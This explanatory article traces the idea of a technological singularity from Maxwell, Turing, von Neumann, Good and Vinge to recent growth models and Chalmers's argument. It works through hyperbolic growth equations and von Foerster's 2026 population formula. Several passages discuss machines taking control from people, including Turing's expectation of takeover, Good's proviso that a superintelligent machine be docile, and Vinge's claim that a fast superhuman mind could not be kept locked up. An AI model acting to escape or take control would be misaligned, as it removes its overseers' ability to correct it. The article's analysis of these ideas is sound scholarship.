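# The technological singularity: how its threshold is defined, and whether machine control of connected devices and robots would mark it

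## Where does the idea of a technological singularity come from?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence, or technological change more generally, changes human affairs so much that earlier ways of understanding them fail. Writers have discussed the idea since the 1950s without agreeing on which event marks the point. Some mean the first machine more intelligent than any person. Others mean the point when machines begin to improve themselves, when growth becomes extremely fast, when forecasting stops working, or when people lose control. These events could come years apart, and some could happen without the others. People who use different definitions can therefore agree on every fact about the state of AI and still disagree about whether the singularity has come. This disagreement now matters in practice, because several heads of AI companies said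 in 2026 that the singularity had begun.

Three terms recur in nearly every account of the singularity. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. A superintelligence, as defined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones. Many accounts present these as stages in which people build AGI, the AGI improves itself, and superintelligence results. But nothing in the definitions requires that sequence. A system that is poor at most things but very good at AI research could start self-improvement before anyone has built AGI, and an AGI could stay near human level for decades if it proved hard to improve.

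### Three images behind the word

"Singularity" was a technical word long before anyone applied it to AI. In mathematics it means a point where a function stops behaving normally, most familiarly by becoming infinite. The function 1/x has a singularity at x = 0 because 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero from above, and has no value at zero itself. Applied to history, the term suggests a curve of technological progress or economic output that heads for infinity at a definite date. Ordinary exponential growth, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil's popular books describe, never becomes infinite at a finite date, so a literal singularity would require faster growth.

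The physicist James Clerk Maxwell used the related word "singular" quite differently in his *Essay on Determinism and Free Will*, a talk given at Cambridge in February 1873. He called a system stable if an infinitely small change in its present state makes only an infinitely small change to its later state, and unstable if such a change can make a finite difference within a finite time. Nobody can predict an unstable system from approximate knowledge, which is the only kind people have. His examples included a rock loosened by frost and balanced on "a singular point of the mountain-side", a spark that sets a forest alight, and a spore that blights all the potatoes. At such points, causes too small for any finite being to take into account can have very large effects.

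Nothing becomes infinite at Maxwell's singular points. He also thought these points were isolated, so prediction usually works well enough, particularly for human crowds. He was writing about free will, and he saw them as opportunities as well as dangers, because he thought all great results of human effort depend on using them when they occur.

The third image comes from black holes, regions from which not even light escapes. Physicists call a black hole's boundary the event horizon and the extremely dense point at its centre the singularity. A text from the Long Now Foundation, an organisation that promotes long-term thinking, makes this distinction and quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who wrote that the laws of science and the ability to predict the future would break down at the singularity. Popular writing about technology often treats the centre and the horizon as the same thing.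 Physical theory fails at the centre but still works at the horizon, where the limit is that an outside observer can see nothing of what lies within and a traveller who has crossed cannot come back. In a large enough black hole, the traveller would notice nothing special when crossing.

Each image suggests something different about the threshold. A curve that runs to infinity gives a date, at least on paper, which the other two images do not. If the singularity resembles one of Maxwell's singular points, such as the balanced rock, people will have more influence over the outcome there than at any other time, so its approach is a reason to act carefully. If it resembles an event horizon, people cannot turn back after crossing it, so they would have to act before they reach it.

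### Turing on machines and control

The expectation that machines would overtake people is older than this use of the word. In 1863 the English author Samuel Butler wrote a letter to a New Zealand newspaper about the evolution of machinery, titled "Darwin Among the Machines", and he returned to the theme in his satirical novel *Erewhon*. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had laid much of the theoretical groundwork for computing, took up the theme from Butler. He presented *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) to a general audience on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme made in Manchester on which a panel discussed each week's talk.

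Turing argued that machines that could think would soon outstrip human powers. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control", and referred his listeners to *Erewhon*.

In Turing's account, as in Butler's, people lose control to machines. Turing's machines improve through long life and conversation, much as a community of scholars does. He did not describe them redesigning themselves, or any sudden, runaway improvement. Nor did he explain how thinking well would give them control of anything, such as a power station.

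### What von Neumann said, and what Ulam wrote

The first known use of "singularity" for a point in technological progress comes from a conversation between the mathematicians John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam (1958) described the conversation in one sentence of *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a long memorial article published the year after von Neumann's death. He wrote that it centred on the ever accelerating progress of technology and on changes in the way people live. Both seemed to lead toward "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human life as we know it "could not continue".

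In context, the sentence is about how much technology in general can change a way of life. It does not mention thinking machines, self-improvement or a date. The sentence before it is on a different subject, von Neumann's fear that civilisation might come to value abstract science less because humanity's interests may change.

The word "essential" may also have a technical meaning that most readers miss. In complex analysis, a branch of mathematics, a function takes nearly every possible value in any neighbourhood of an essential singularity, however small. Mathematicians can often extend a function beyond the region where they first defined it, by a procedure called analytic continuation, but they cannot extend it through a singular point. On the next page Ulam wrote that von Neumann's enormous knowledge of history shaped his views of the future through "a sort of analytic continuation".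 Together, the two remarks may imply that the singularity is where this method of forecasting from the past fails, which would make "could not continue" close to a pun. This reading is plausible, but Ulam did not draw the connection himself.

A more popular reading credits von Neumann with the idea of the AI singularity. Singularity Weblog's *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity* says he was the first to speak of a looming event horizon in human history, but Ulam's sentence does not mention an event horizon. Smith points out in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes* that the magazine presented the sentence as a 1958 quotation from von Neumann, a year after his death. The wording is Ulam's paraphrase, and it is about technology as a whole. Von Neumann may well deserve credit for the metaphor, but he did not define a singularity of machine intelligence.

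Von Neumann's own writing supports this. In *Can we survive technology?*, an essay for *Fortune* magazine, von Neumann (1955) described a crisis that he expected to develop far beyond all earlier patterns by 1980. He argued that human reaction times and habits set the pace of most activities, so faster technology had enlarged the area each operation affected more than it had shortened the time it took. The size of the Earth limited that expansion, and the limit was now close. Nuclear weapons had made even large countries too small to defend. He wrote that nobody could say when or how the crisis would end, or what would follow it. This is very close to Ulam's report of an accelerating trend, a limit and an unknown condition beyond it. In the essay, the pressure of weapons, energy and communications on a finite planet drives the trend. Ulam did not date the conversation, so the match is indirect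 evidence, but it is better evidence than a guess based on later authors' use of the word.

Muehlhauser (2012), in a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, quotes a 1949 passage in which von Neumann discussed automata, meaning abstract self-operating machines, that build other automata. Automata below a critical level of complexity can produce only simpler ones, but above that level the process "can become explosive", because each automaton can produce others that are more complex and more capable. Muehlhauser judges that this came very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. It did come close, although the passage concerns complexity and reproduction and does not mention intelligence. Von Neumann had therefore thought about machines that make better machines, and he had talked with Ulam about a singularity in history, but Ulam's sentence does not connect the two ideas. Other people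 later connected them.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, developed his famous argument in stages. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could be put to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. Good (1962) described a way to get there, starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Someone who could build that could probably reach the level of a human baby at many times the cost, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. The builders would then educate the machine, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

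The most widely quoted version of the idea is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). According to his note on its origins, reproduced in the flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964*, he based it on talks from October 1962 and January 1963 and finished the text in May 1964.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
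2. The design of machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

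The second step is hard to dispute, and the third is stronger than it may look. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so if it is better than people at designing machines, it should be able to design one better than itself. The problem is the fourth step, because a series of ever better machines does not have to lead to an explosion. Suppose each improvement is half the size of the one before. Every machine is then better than its predecessor, but the total improvement never exceeds twice the first one. An explosion requires the gains to hold up as the problems grow harder, and the word "unquestionably" is not evidence that they would.

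The argument also covers designing machines but not building them. Good considered the cost of bigger machines in 1962, but the five steps leave out factories, electricity and workers. This hardly matters for software improvements, but if each new generation needs new hardware, the speed of the explosion depends on how fast people or machines can make and install it.

Later writers often shorten the fifth step to the phrase about the last invention, which changes the meaning by dropping the proviso that the machine be docile. In Good's argument, the explosion follows from the first four steps whether or not the machine is docile, but people can safely leave invention to it only if it is. Control is therefore a separate question from the explosion, and Good thought that people might or might not achieve it. In 1959 he had written that the outcome might be a Utopia or the extermination of the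 human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Yet he opened the later paper with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine.

Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, so he was wrong about the timing, but that doesn't affect the logic of the five steps.

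### Vinge gives the singularity its modern meaning

Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined the word "singularity" with the argument. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. The magazine *Omni* published his short opinion piece in January 1983. He calls it "My first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

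In the *Omni* piece he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. He compared the transition that would follow to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", because nobody could see into it beforehand, and he expected people to lose their understanding of the world. Theory fails at that centre. Many later writers prefer the image of the event horizon, which does not appear in the passage. The problem mattered to him as a novelist, because a realistic story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to prevent the arrival of greater minds and keep the world intelligible. According to the Long Now Foundation, he turned this difficulty into a mystery in the stories collected as *Across Realtime*, in which a few characters emerge from isolation in time and find that the rest of humanity has vanished, and nobody knows what happened.

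The full statement came ten years later, at a symposium in Westlake, Ohio, whose proceedings NASA published as *Vision-21* (1993). In the abstract of the original version, Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a slightly changed magazine text, lists four ways in which it might happen:

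- People may develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, may "wake up" as superhumanly intelligent entities.
- The interfaces between people and computers may become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists may find means to improve the natural human intellect.

The first three depend on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement of hardware over the preceding decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already spent thirty years promising results within thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. About four years of that period remain.

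Only the first route is an AI project in the usual sense. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, and thought it was very likely easier than pure AI because evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in humans. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He said the Internet was progressing fastest of all the projects he listed, and in the NASA version he added that it might bring on the singularity before anything else did. On this second route, the network and its millions of users become intelligent together. People who connect the singularity with the Internet usually imagine instead a separate machine mind taking over a network from outside.

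Vinge based his case for such drastic consequences on speed. Animals can adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests variations by letting them live or die. People can test ideas in their heads by asking what would happen if they tried them, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A greater intelligence could run such simulations much faster still, and could work on creating even more intelligent entities in even less time. This adds to Good's loop a reason why each turn might take less time than the last. It does not fully fix the problem with Good's fourth step, because faster thought helps most where thinking is what limits progress, and some experiments cannot be sped up by faster thinking.

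#### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. By "weak superhumanity" he meant a mind of roughly human quality that runs much faster. In arguing that nobody could keep such a mind locked up, he imagined one running a million times faster, at which rate it would experience a year in about half a minute. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed. He admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like, but he illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog.

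The distinction between weak and strong superhuman intelligence explains a claim Vinge otherwise only asserted, that beings more intelligent than people would soon follow machines equal to them. The weak kind would follow almost automatically, since running a human-level program on faster hardware makes it weakly superhuman. The strong kind would require a real discovery about minds, which might not come quickly. Yet Vinge thought people should base their best guesses about the world after the singularity on the strong kind, and he complained that most speculation concerned only the weak kind.

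#### Why superhumanity is the essence

Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence and noted that von Neumann had used the word "singularity", but appeared to be thinking of normal progress rather than the creation of superhuman intellect. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," Vinge wrote, and without it people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In the 2001 interview he granted that he and von Neumann shared the idea of a future that becomes unknowable because technology has advanced so far. But Vinge thought the fundamental reason was that technology creates something smarter than humans, after which the creative impetus no longer comes from them.

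In Vinge's view, a world could have astonishing technology without crossing the threshold. He illustrated this by describing a future in which the singularity never happens. Most participants at a 1992 workshop had estimated that computers would match the raw power of the human brain in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that the computers of the time might fall short by a factor of as much as ten billion. If that minority was right, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design work needed for further improvement. They would have some very powerful machines, but none would ever wake up. The period would look like a golden age, but progress would have ended.

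It follows that neither rapid change nor social upheaval is enough for Vinge's singularity. However, he described the singularity in two ways. He first applied the word to an effect, a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and a few lines later gave its essence as a cause, the arrival of superhuman minds. He could treat these as one event because he expected them almost together, writing that the posthuman era might begin a month or two after the breakthrough, or even a day or two. But if superhuman intelligence arrived gradually, through better interfaces and networks, and the world stayed roughly intelligible for years afterwards, the date of the singularity would depend on which description was used.

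## Does a singularity require something to become infinite?

Vinge's threshold is the arrival of superhuman minds, which do not have to be infinite in any respect. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses the stricter mathematical sense of the word, defining a singularity as an infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time. By that definition, very fast growth alone is not enough. An economy that doubled every month would grow about four-thousandfold in a year, and it could keep doubling forever without a singularity.

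### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Let x be the size of something that grows, such as a population or the speed of the best computer. In exponential growth, x grows in proportion to its own size:

dx/dt = kx

The solution is x = x0·e^(kt), where x0 is the starting size and the constant k is the growth rate, so x is finite at every date. If x0 is 1 and k is 0.05 a year, x doubles about every 14 years and reaches about 5 × 10^21 after a thousand years.

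Hyperbolic growth has a larger exponent, with a standing for any number greater than 0:

dx/dt = kx^(1+a)

The growth rate is now kx^a, so it rises as x rises. To find out where this leads, put everything containing x on one side and integrate from the starting size:

(x0^(−a) − x^(−a)) / a = kt

As x grows without limit, x^(−a) shrinks to zero, so the left side can never exceed x0^(−a)/a. Time on the right side keeps running, however, and x becomes infinite when the two sides meet at that value:

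t = 1 / (a·k·x0^a)

Since k·x0^a is just the growth rate at the start, the waiting time is 1 divided by a times the starting growth rate. With x0 = 1, a = 1 and a starting rate of 5 per cent a year, that is 20 years. The two curves begin at the same size and the same rate:

| Years | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 19 | 2.59 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 2.70 | 200 |
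| 20 | 2.72 | infinite |

Halfway to the singularity, the curves are still fairly close, so someone with rough data might not be able to tell which one the data fit.

The doubling times explain the difference. On this hyperbolic curve the first doubling takes ten years, the next five, the next two and a half, and the infinite series adds up to 20 years. Exponential doublings all take the same time, so their sum has no limit. If the doublings took a year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, growth would be faster than exponential, but the total time would still have no limit and x would never become infinite. A singularity therefore needs doubling times that shrink quickly enough for their sum to be finite, and the number a measures how quickly they shrink.

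### The population that was due to become infinite in 2026

World population is the best-known real quantity fitted to such a curve. In November 1960 *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", a paper by the Austrian-American physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot.

In most animal populations crowding slows growth, because the animals compete for food and space. Von Foerster and his students suggested that people might be different. People communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might be better at overcoming hardship and might grow faster for each person in it. That assumption gives the hyperbolic equation. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population going back to the time of Christ, and obtained

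N = 1.79 × 10^11 / T^0.99

where N is the number of people and T is the number of years left until 2026.87. The exponent corresponds to a = 1/0.99, or about 1.01, so this is almost exactly the simple case in the table above. Population roughly doubles each time the remaining years halve. The formula typically missed the data by about 7 per cent.

In the middle of 1960, 66.37 years remained. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives 63.6, and the division then gives 2.8 billion people. By the middle of 2020 only 6.37 years remained. The table compares the results for both dates, and two others calculated the same way, with the actual populations.

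| Middle of | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1993 | 5.6 billion | 5.6 billion |
| 2020 | 28.6 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 2024 | 76 billion | 8.2 billion |

For about thirty years, then, the real population was larger than the formula predicted. Stuart Umpleby's website lists follow-ups including "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) says population began to fall behind around 1993, which agrees with the table. In IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), the economist Javier Birchenall dates the formula's failure to around the 1980s. Both dates can be right, because the growth rate dropped below the formula's rate first, and the total took some years to fall behind because it had started from a lead.

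The formula stopped fitting because people began to have fewer children. World population growth peaked at about 2.3 per cent a year in 1963, according to figures in IBTimes UK, when the formula required only about 1.6 per cent. The real rate then fell while the required rate kept rising, to more than 15 per cent a year by 2020. Women of childbearing age make up roughly a quarter of all people, so even if every one of them had a baby every year and nobody died, population would grow by about 25 per cent a year. The required rate passes this biological limit in late 2022, four years before the formula's singularity.

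On the predicted day, UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) described the model as exponential, but the model assumes that the growth rate keeps rising. That assumption accounts for almost all of its error. If population had grown exponentially from 3.0 billion in 1960 at 1.5 per cent a year, the rate the formula gives for that year, it would have reached about 7.8 billion in 2024, close to the actual figure. This is partly luck, since actual growth was first faster than that and then slower.

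More data would not have exposed the mistake. The paper claims that Charlemagne, using the population figures available in his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The estimates converged on 2026 because the same process had been at work throughout, and no amount of fitting could reveal that the process was about to change. The paper does note a problem in the distant past, where the formula puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before any estimate of when the universe began.

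Von Foerster probably never expected population to become infinite. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not really believe in it. The date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, and von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, chose the day partly because it was his birthday. MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, reports from von Foerster's papers that he and his students first planned for humanity to "choke" to death and then settled on "be squeezed". Von Foerster also worked in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, and the paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, thinks this was the real argument, and that commentators who treat the paper as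 a failed forecast have missed the joke. The world birth rate is now slightly less than half of what it was in 1960, though no central control brought it down.

Still, the acceleration was real. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko repeated the exercise with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that growth was slow and exponential at first, then gradually sped up, and became hyperbolic only from about 1700. Extrapolating that last phase gives an infinite population in 2030. The hyperbola described a few centuries quite well, but the date it gave was useless as a prediction.

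Researchers marked the day with a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna. Many participants were thinking about a possible singularity in AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026). The comparison is fair because the best-known mathematical arguments for an AI singularity use the same equation.

### When computers design computers

The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published an early version in 1985. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) summarises it as a model of the "effective" computer-science community, meaning people and AI systems together. That community grows as more money goes into AI and as each dollar buys more computing power.

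Hutter calls this the most compelling argument for a singularity and quotes a version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. Once AI systems as able as people do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The systems then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, the fourth three months, and so on. The series adds up to four years. Hutter remarks that, if the argument is sound, Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, implies its own breakdown through acceleration rather than the slowdown most people expect.

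Like Good's argument, this one leaves out manufacturing. After twenty doublings, the next one would have to take about a minute. That minute would feel like two years to the machines, which may be plenty of time to design a better chip, but the factory would still have only a minute to make it.

Kendiukhov, an economist, wrote the feedback as an equation in two phases. Let A be the level of AI and I the fixed intelligence of human engineers. While people do the engineering, A grows exponentially at the rate kI. When A reaches I, the AI takes over as engineer, so A replaces I in the equation:

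dA/dt = kA²

This is hyperbolic growth with a = 1. As an illustration, he measured A by processor performance, assumed that it doubled every 18 months, and set human intelligence at 100 times the level of the machines of the time. AI then takes about 10 years to match people and about 2.2 more to become infinite, or about 12 years in total. The 2.2 years follows from the same argument as Solomonoff's, except that the doubling time is 18 months instead of two years and the speed-up is continuous.

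He called the moment when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence a weak singularity, and the moment when it approaches infinity in finite time a strong singularity. He prefers the strong definition because it avoids disputes about measurement. Estimates of the brain's computing power, for instance, run from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations a second, so people could argue for decades about whether a machine had matched it. If A becomes infinite, it has passed every level of A that anyone might propose, but that would not settle whether a different kind of threshold had been crossed, such as people losing control of the machines.

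An error in I has little effect in this model. If people are ten times further ahead than Kendiukhov assumed, exponential growth makes up the difference in about five years, and the last phase still takes 2.2 years. The exponent matters much more. Kendiukhov also considered the general case, in which A grows as kA^n and a singularity occurs whenever n is greater than 1. If the growth rate at the switch stays the same, lowering n from 2 to 1.1 lengthens the last phase from about 2 years to about 22. If the growth rate depends only on the logarithm of the engineer's intelligence, growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity, because the doubling times shrink too slowly, in the pattern described earlier (a half, a third, a quarter). Kendiukhov cites the roboticist Hans Moravec and Kurzweil for this kind of growth.

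The outcome therefore depends on how much faster a more intelligent engineer makes progress, which cannot be determined from past trends. Kendiukhov points out that, whatever form this relationship takes, k can be chosen to fit the growth seen so far. The forms predict different growth only once AI does a noticeable share of the engineering. He suggests looking for an early sign, since AI may well become good at designing AI before it matches people in general. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so a lasting upward bend might mean that hyperbolic growth had begun.

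### The returns parameter r

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked the same question about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software on a fixed stock of computers. This avoids the problem of the chip factory. The outcome depends on a parameter r, the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research put into it doubles.

Good ideas usually get harder to find, so each doubling of software takes more research than the last. But each doubling also doubles the speed at which AI systems do research. If r is 1, total research has to double for each doubling of software, so the two effects cancel. Every doubling then takes the same amount of time, and growth is exponential. If r is 2, total research has to grow by only about 41 per cent each time. That is less than the increase in research speed, so each doubling takes less time than the last.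 If r is one half, total research has to quadruple each time, and each doubling takes longer than the last even though machines do all the research.

Software S is proportional to R^r, where R is total research, and R grows at a rate proportional to S. Combining the two gives the hyperbolic equation again, with a = 1 − 1/r, which is positive exactly when r exceeds 1.

Suppose that software is doubling once a year when AI systems take over the research. The blow-up formula gives the following times to infinity:

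| r | Time to infinity |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 years |
| 1.2 | 8.7 years |
| 1.05 | 30 years |
| 1 or less | never |

An estimate of r that is off by a few tenths can therefore change the forecast from an explosion within a decade to none at all. Measuring r is also hard, because it requires histories of software quality and research effort, and neither has a natural unit. Human researchers did the work in most of the available history, and AI systems might get different returns, particularly if progress depends on large experiments, because thinking faster does not give an AI researcher more computers to run them on.

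The value of r doesn't have to stay constant either. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Toby Walsh (2016) argues that AI research has typically made easy gains early and then run into great difficulty. He also cites what Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the complexity brake, the tendency of a science to need ever more specialised knowledge as it goes deeper. Both are reasons to expect r to fall. An explosion could then begin with r above 1, run for several doublings and die out when r dropped below 1. That seems more realistic than a curve that runs to infinity, and how much such an explosion would matter depends on how many doublings occurred before it died out.

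### What economists have looked for

Economists have known for decades that growth models can produce infinities. Kendiukhov mentions a 1993 model by Michael Kremer in which several factors of production interact to produce a singularity that none of them would cause alone. Such models never became popular, partly for lack of evidence and partly because they require that returns not diminish, the same condition that r expresses for software.

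In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus devised empirical tests for an approaching economic singularity, by which he meant a marked acceleration of growth. According to Kendiukhov, the results tended to show that it was not near. Kendiukhov also objects that the tests do not distinguish growth that reaches infinity at some date from growth that never does.

Looking for acceleration is a sensible test, since a rising growth rate distinguishes a hyperbolic curve from an exponential one, but it can only detect an explosion that is already under way. In Kendiukhov's model, growth is purely exponential until machines take over the engineering, so an economist testing it one year before the switch would find nothing unusual. Nordhaus's result is good evidence that no economic singularity had begun by 2015. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if AI systems came to do most research,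 so measurements of how much research they do in 2026 are more informative.

### Speed and intelligence

So far "the level of AI" has meant computing speed in one model and software quality in another, as if either were the same as intelligence. Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, which is a rapid increase in computational resources, from an intelligence explosion, which is a rapid increase in intelligence to far beyond the human level. Taken strictly, Solomonoff's argument yields only a speed explosion, because it describes researchers of human ability who work faster and faster. Vinge called this weak superhumanity. Walsh illustrates the distinction with Vinge's example of a dog, which would still be unlikely to play chess if it thought faster.

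Hutter imagines a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world and asks who would notice an explosion. If the programs and their world speed up together, those inside may feel no change, because their clocks speed up too. Outsiders would see different things depending on where the extra computing comes from. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers. Human observers might at first record events and study them in slow motion, falling further behind, but eventually they could measure only crude physical quantities such as heat. Hutter adds that perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, so a very advanced society might too. In an outward explosion, computers of fixed efficiency take over more and more matter. Humans would certainly notice that, since they would compete with the computers for resources and probably lose.

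Hutter concludes that humans would not witness a true intelligence singularity in either case. He then asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened at all if neither the insiders nor the outsiders experience one. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a usable threshold. Even if machine intelligence did become infinite on some date, the people living through it could not confirm it, and they would have had to recognise the change by some other sign long before.

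### Walsh's objection

Walsh opens his case against the singularity with what he calls two mathematical quibbles. The first is that the function 1/(1 − t) becomes infinite at t = 1, but many proponents argue only for exponential growth, which never becomes infinite. The second is that the shape of the curve depends on the scale. Intelligence has no natural unit, and exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

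Both points are correct, and the point about scales counts more against exponential growth than against hyperbolic growth. Hyperbolic growth such as 1/(1 − t) still goes to infinity at t = 1 on a logarithmic scale, which supports Kendiukhov's claim that the strong definition is the less ambiguous one. But on a scale with a maximum, such as the percentage of tasks a machine can do, the same curve rises to an ordinary finite value at t = 1.

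After these quibbles, Walsh defines the singularity as exponential growth that carries machine intelligence orders of magnitude past the human level. He rejects that too, mainly because being good at a task is different from being good at improving at it. He observed that deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but the learning algorithms had not improved themselves; people had improved them, with much effort. He wrote this in 2016, when AI systems contributed very little to AI research, so the observation needs checking against current systems. Even so, Walsh expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years. In Kendiukhov's terms, he was predicting a weak singularity without a strong one.

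Hutter had already answered the complaint about infinity in 2012. He agrees that the laws of physics will probably prevent a singularity in the strict sense. But he thinks today's computers are so far from the physical limits that turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would be a reasonable approximation to one. A much more modest approximation could still matter. If Solomonoff's series stopped after ten doublings, the machines would think about a thousand times faster than at the start and experience a year in under nine hours. People would be unable to keep up with what the machines were doing, even though every quantity is finite.

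This reply is right that it matters little in practice whether a curve has a vertical asymptote. Kendiukhov himself treats the infinity as a way to model a change of regime, not as something that could happen. Von Foerster's formula is a good example of this use. Population never came near the vertical part of the curve, but growth that had sped up for centuries had to stop speeding up before 2026, and it did.

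A hyperbolic curve becomes infinite at a date that anyone can calculate from its constants. An exponential curve has no such date, because it grows by the same percentage in every period. It looks equally steep from every point on it, with the recent past always seeming flat and the near future seeming to rise sharply. If AI progress is exponential, or is hyperbolic for a while and then levels off, the growth curve alone can't be used to date the singularity, and the date has to come from some event in the world.

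## What event do different authors take as the threshold?

Most definitions of the singularity fall into five families, which place the threshold at superhuman intelligence, self-improvement, rapid change that leads people to merge with machines, a jump in economic growth, or the limit of human understanding. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats most definitions as compatible, with each emphasising a different aspect of similar phenomena. The differences are easy to miss because most authors expect several of these events to happen together, but different evidence would be needed to show that each had happened.

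### Machines exceed people

Vinge put the threshold at the arrival of superhuman intelligence. The most careful argument that such intelligence will arrive comes from the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, who defined three levels:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

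Chalmers's argument has three premises: there will be AI before long; if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build the next machine. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is much slower than Good or Vinge expected. He thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, or before about 2040.

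Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued that no ordinary computer can do what the brain does. Chalmers replies that an artificial system need not be an ordinary computer, and could use whatever physical processes the brain uses. John Searle and other philosophers had argued that a simulated brain might have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

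The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Some methods are extendible, meaning that improving the method produces a more intelligent result. Sexual reproduction reliably creates human-level intelligence, but improving the process does not produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain has the same limitation, since a more accurate simulation of an ordinary person is still only as intelligent as that person. Programs and learning algorithms, however, can nearly always be improved. An opponent would have to claim that human intelligence happens to lie at a maximum, or that human ability to build minds stops at exactly the human level. Either would be a strange coincidence, and Chalmers finds neither very plausible.

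The third premise is Good's argument with its missing assumption added, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, then after 49 generations the machines are a hundred times as intelligent as the first. If the gains halve each time instead, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

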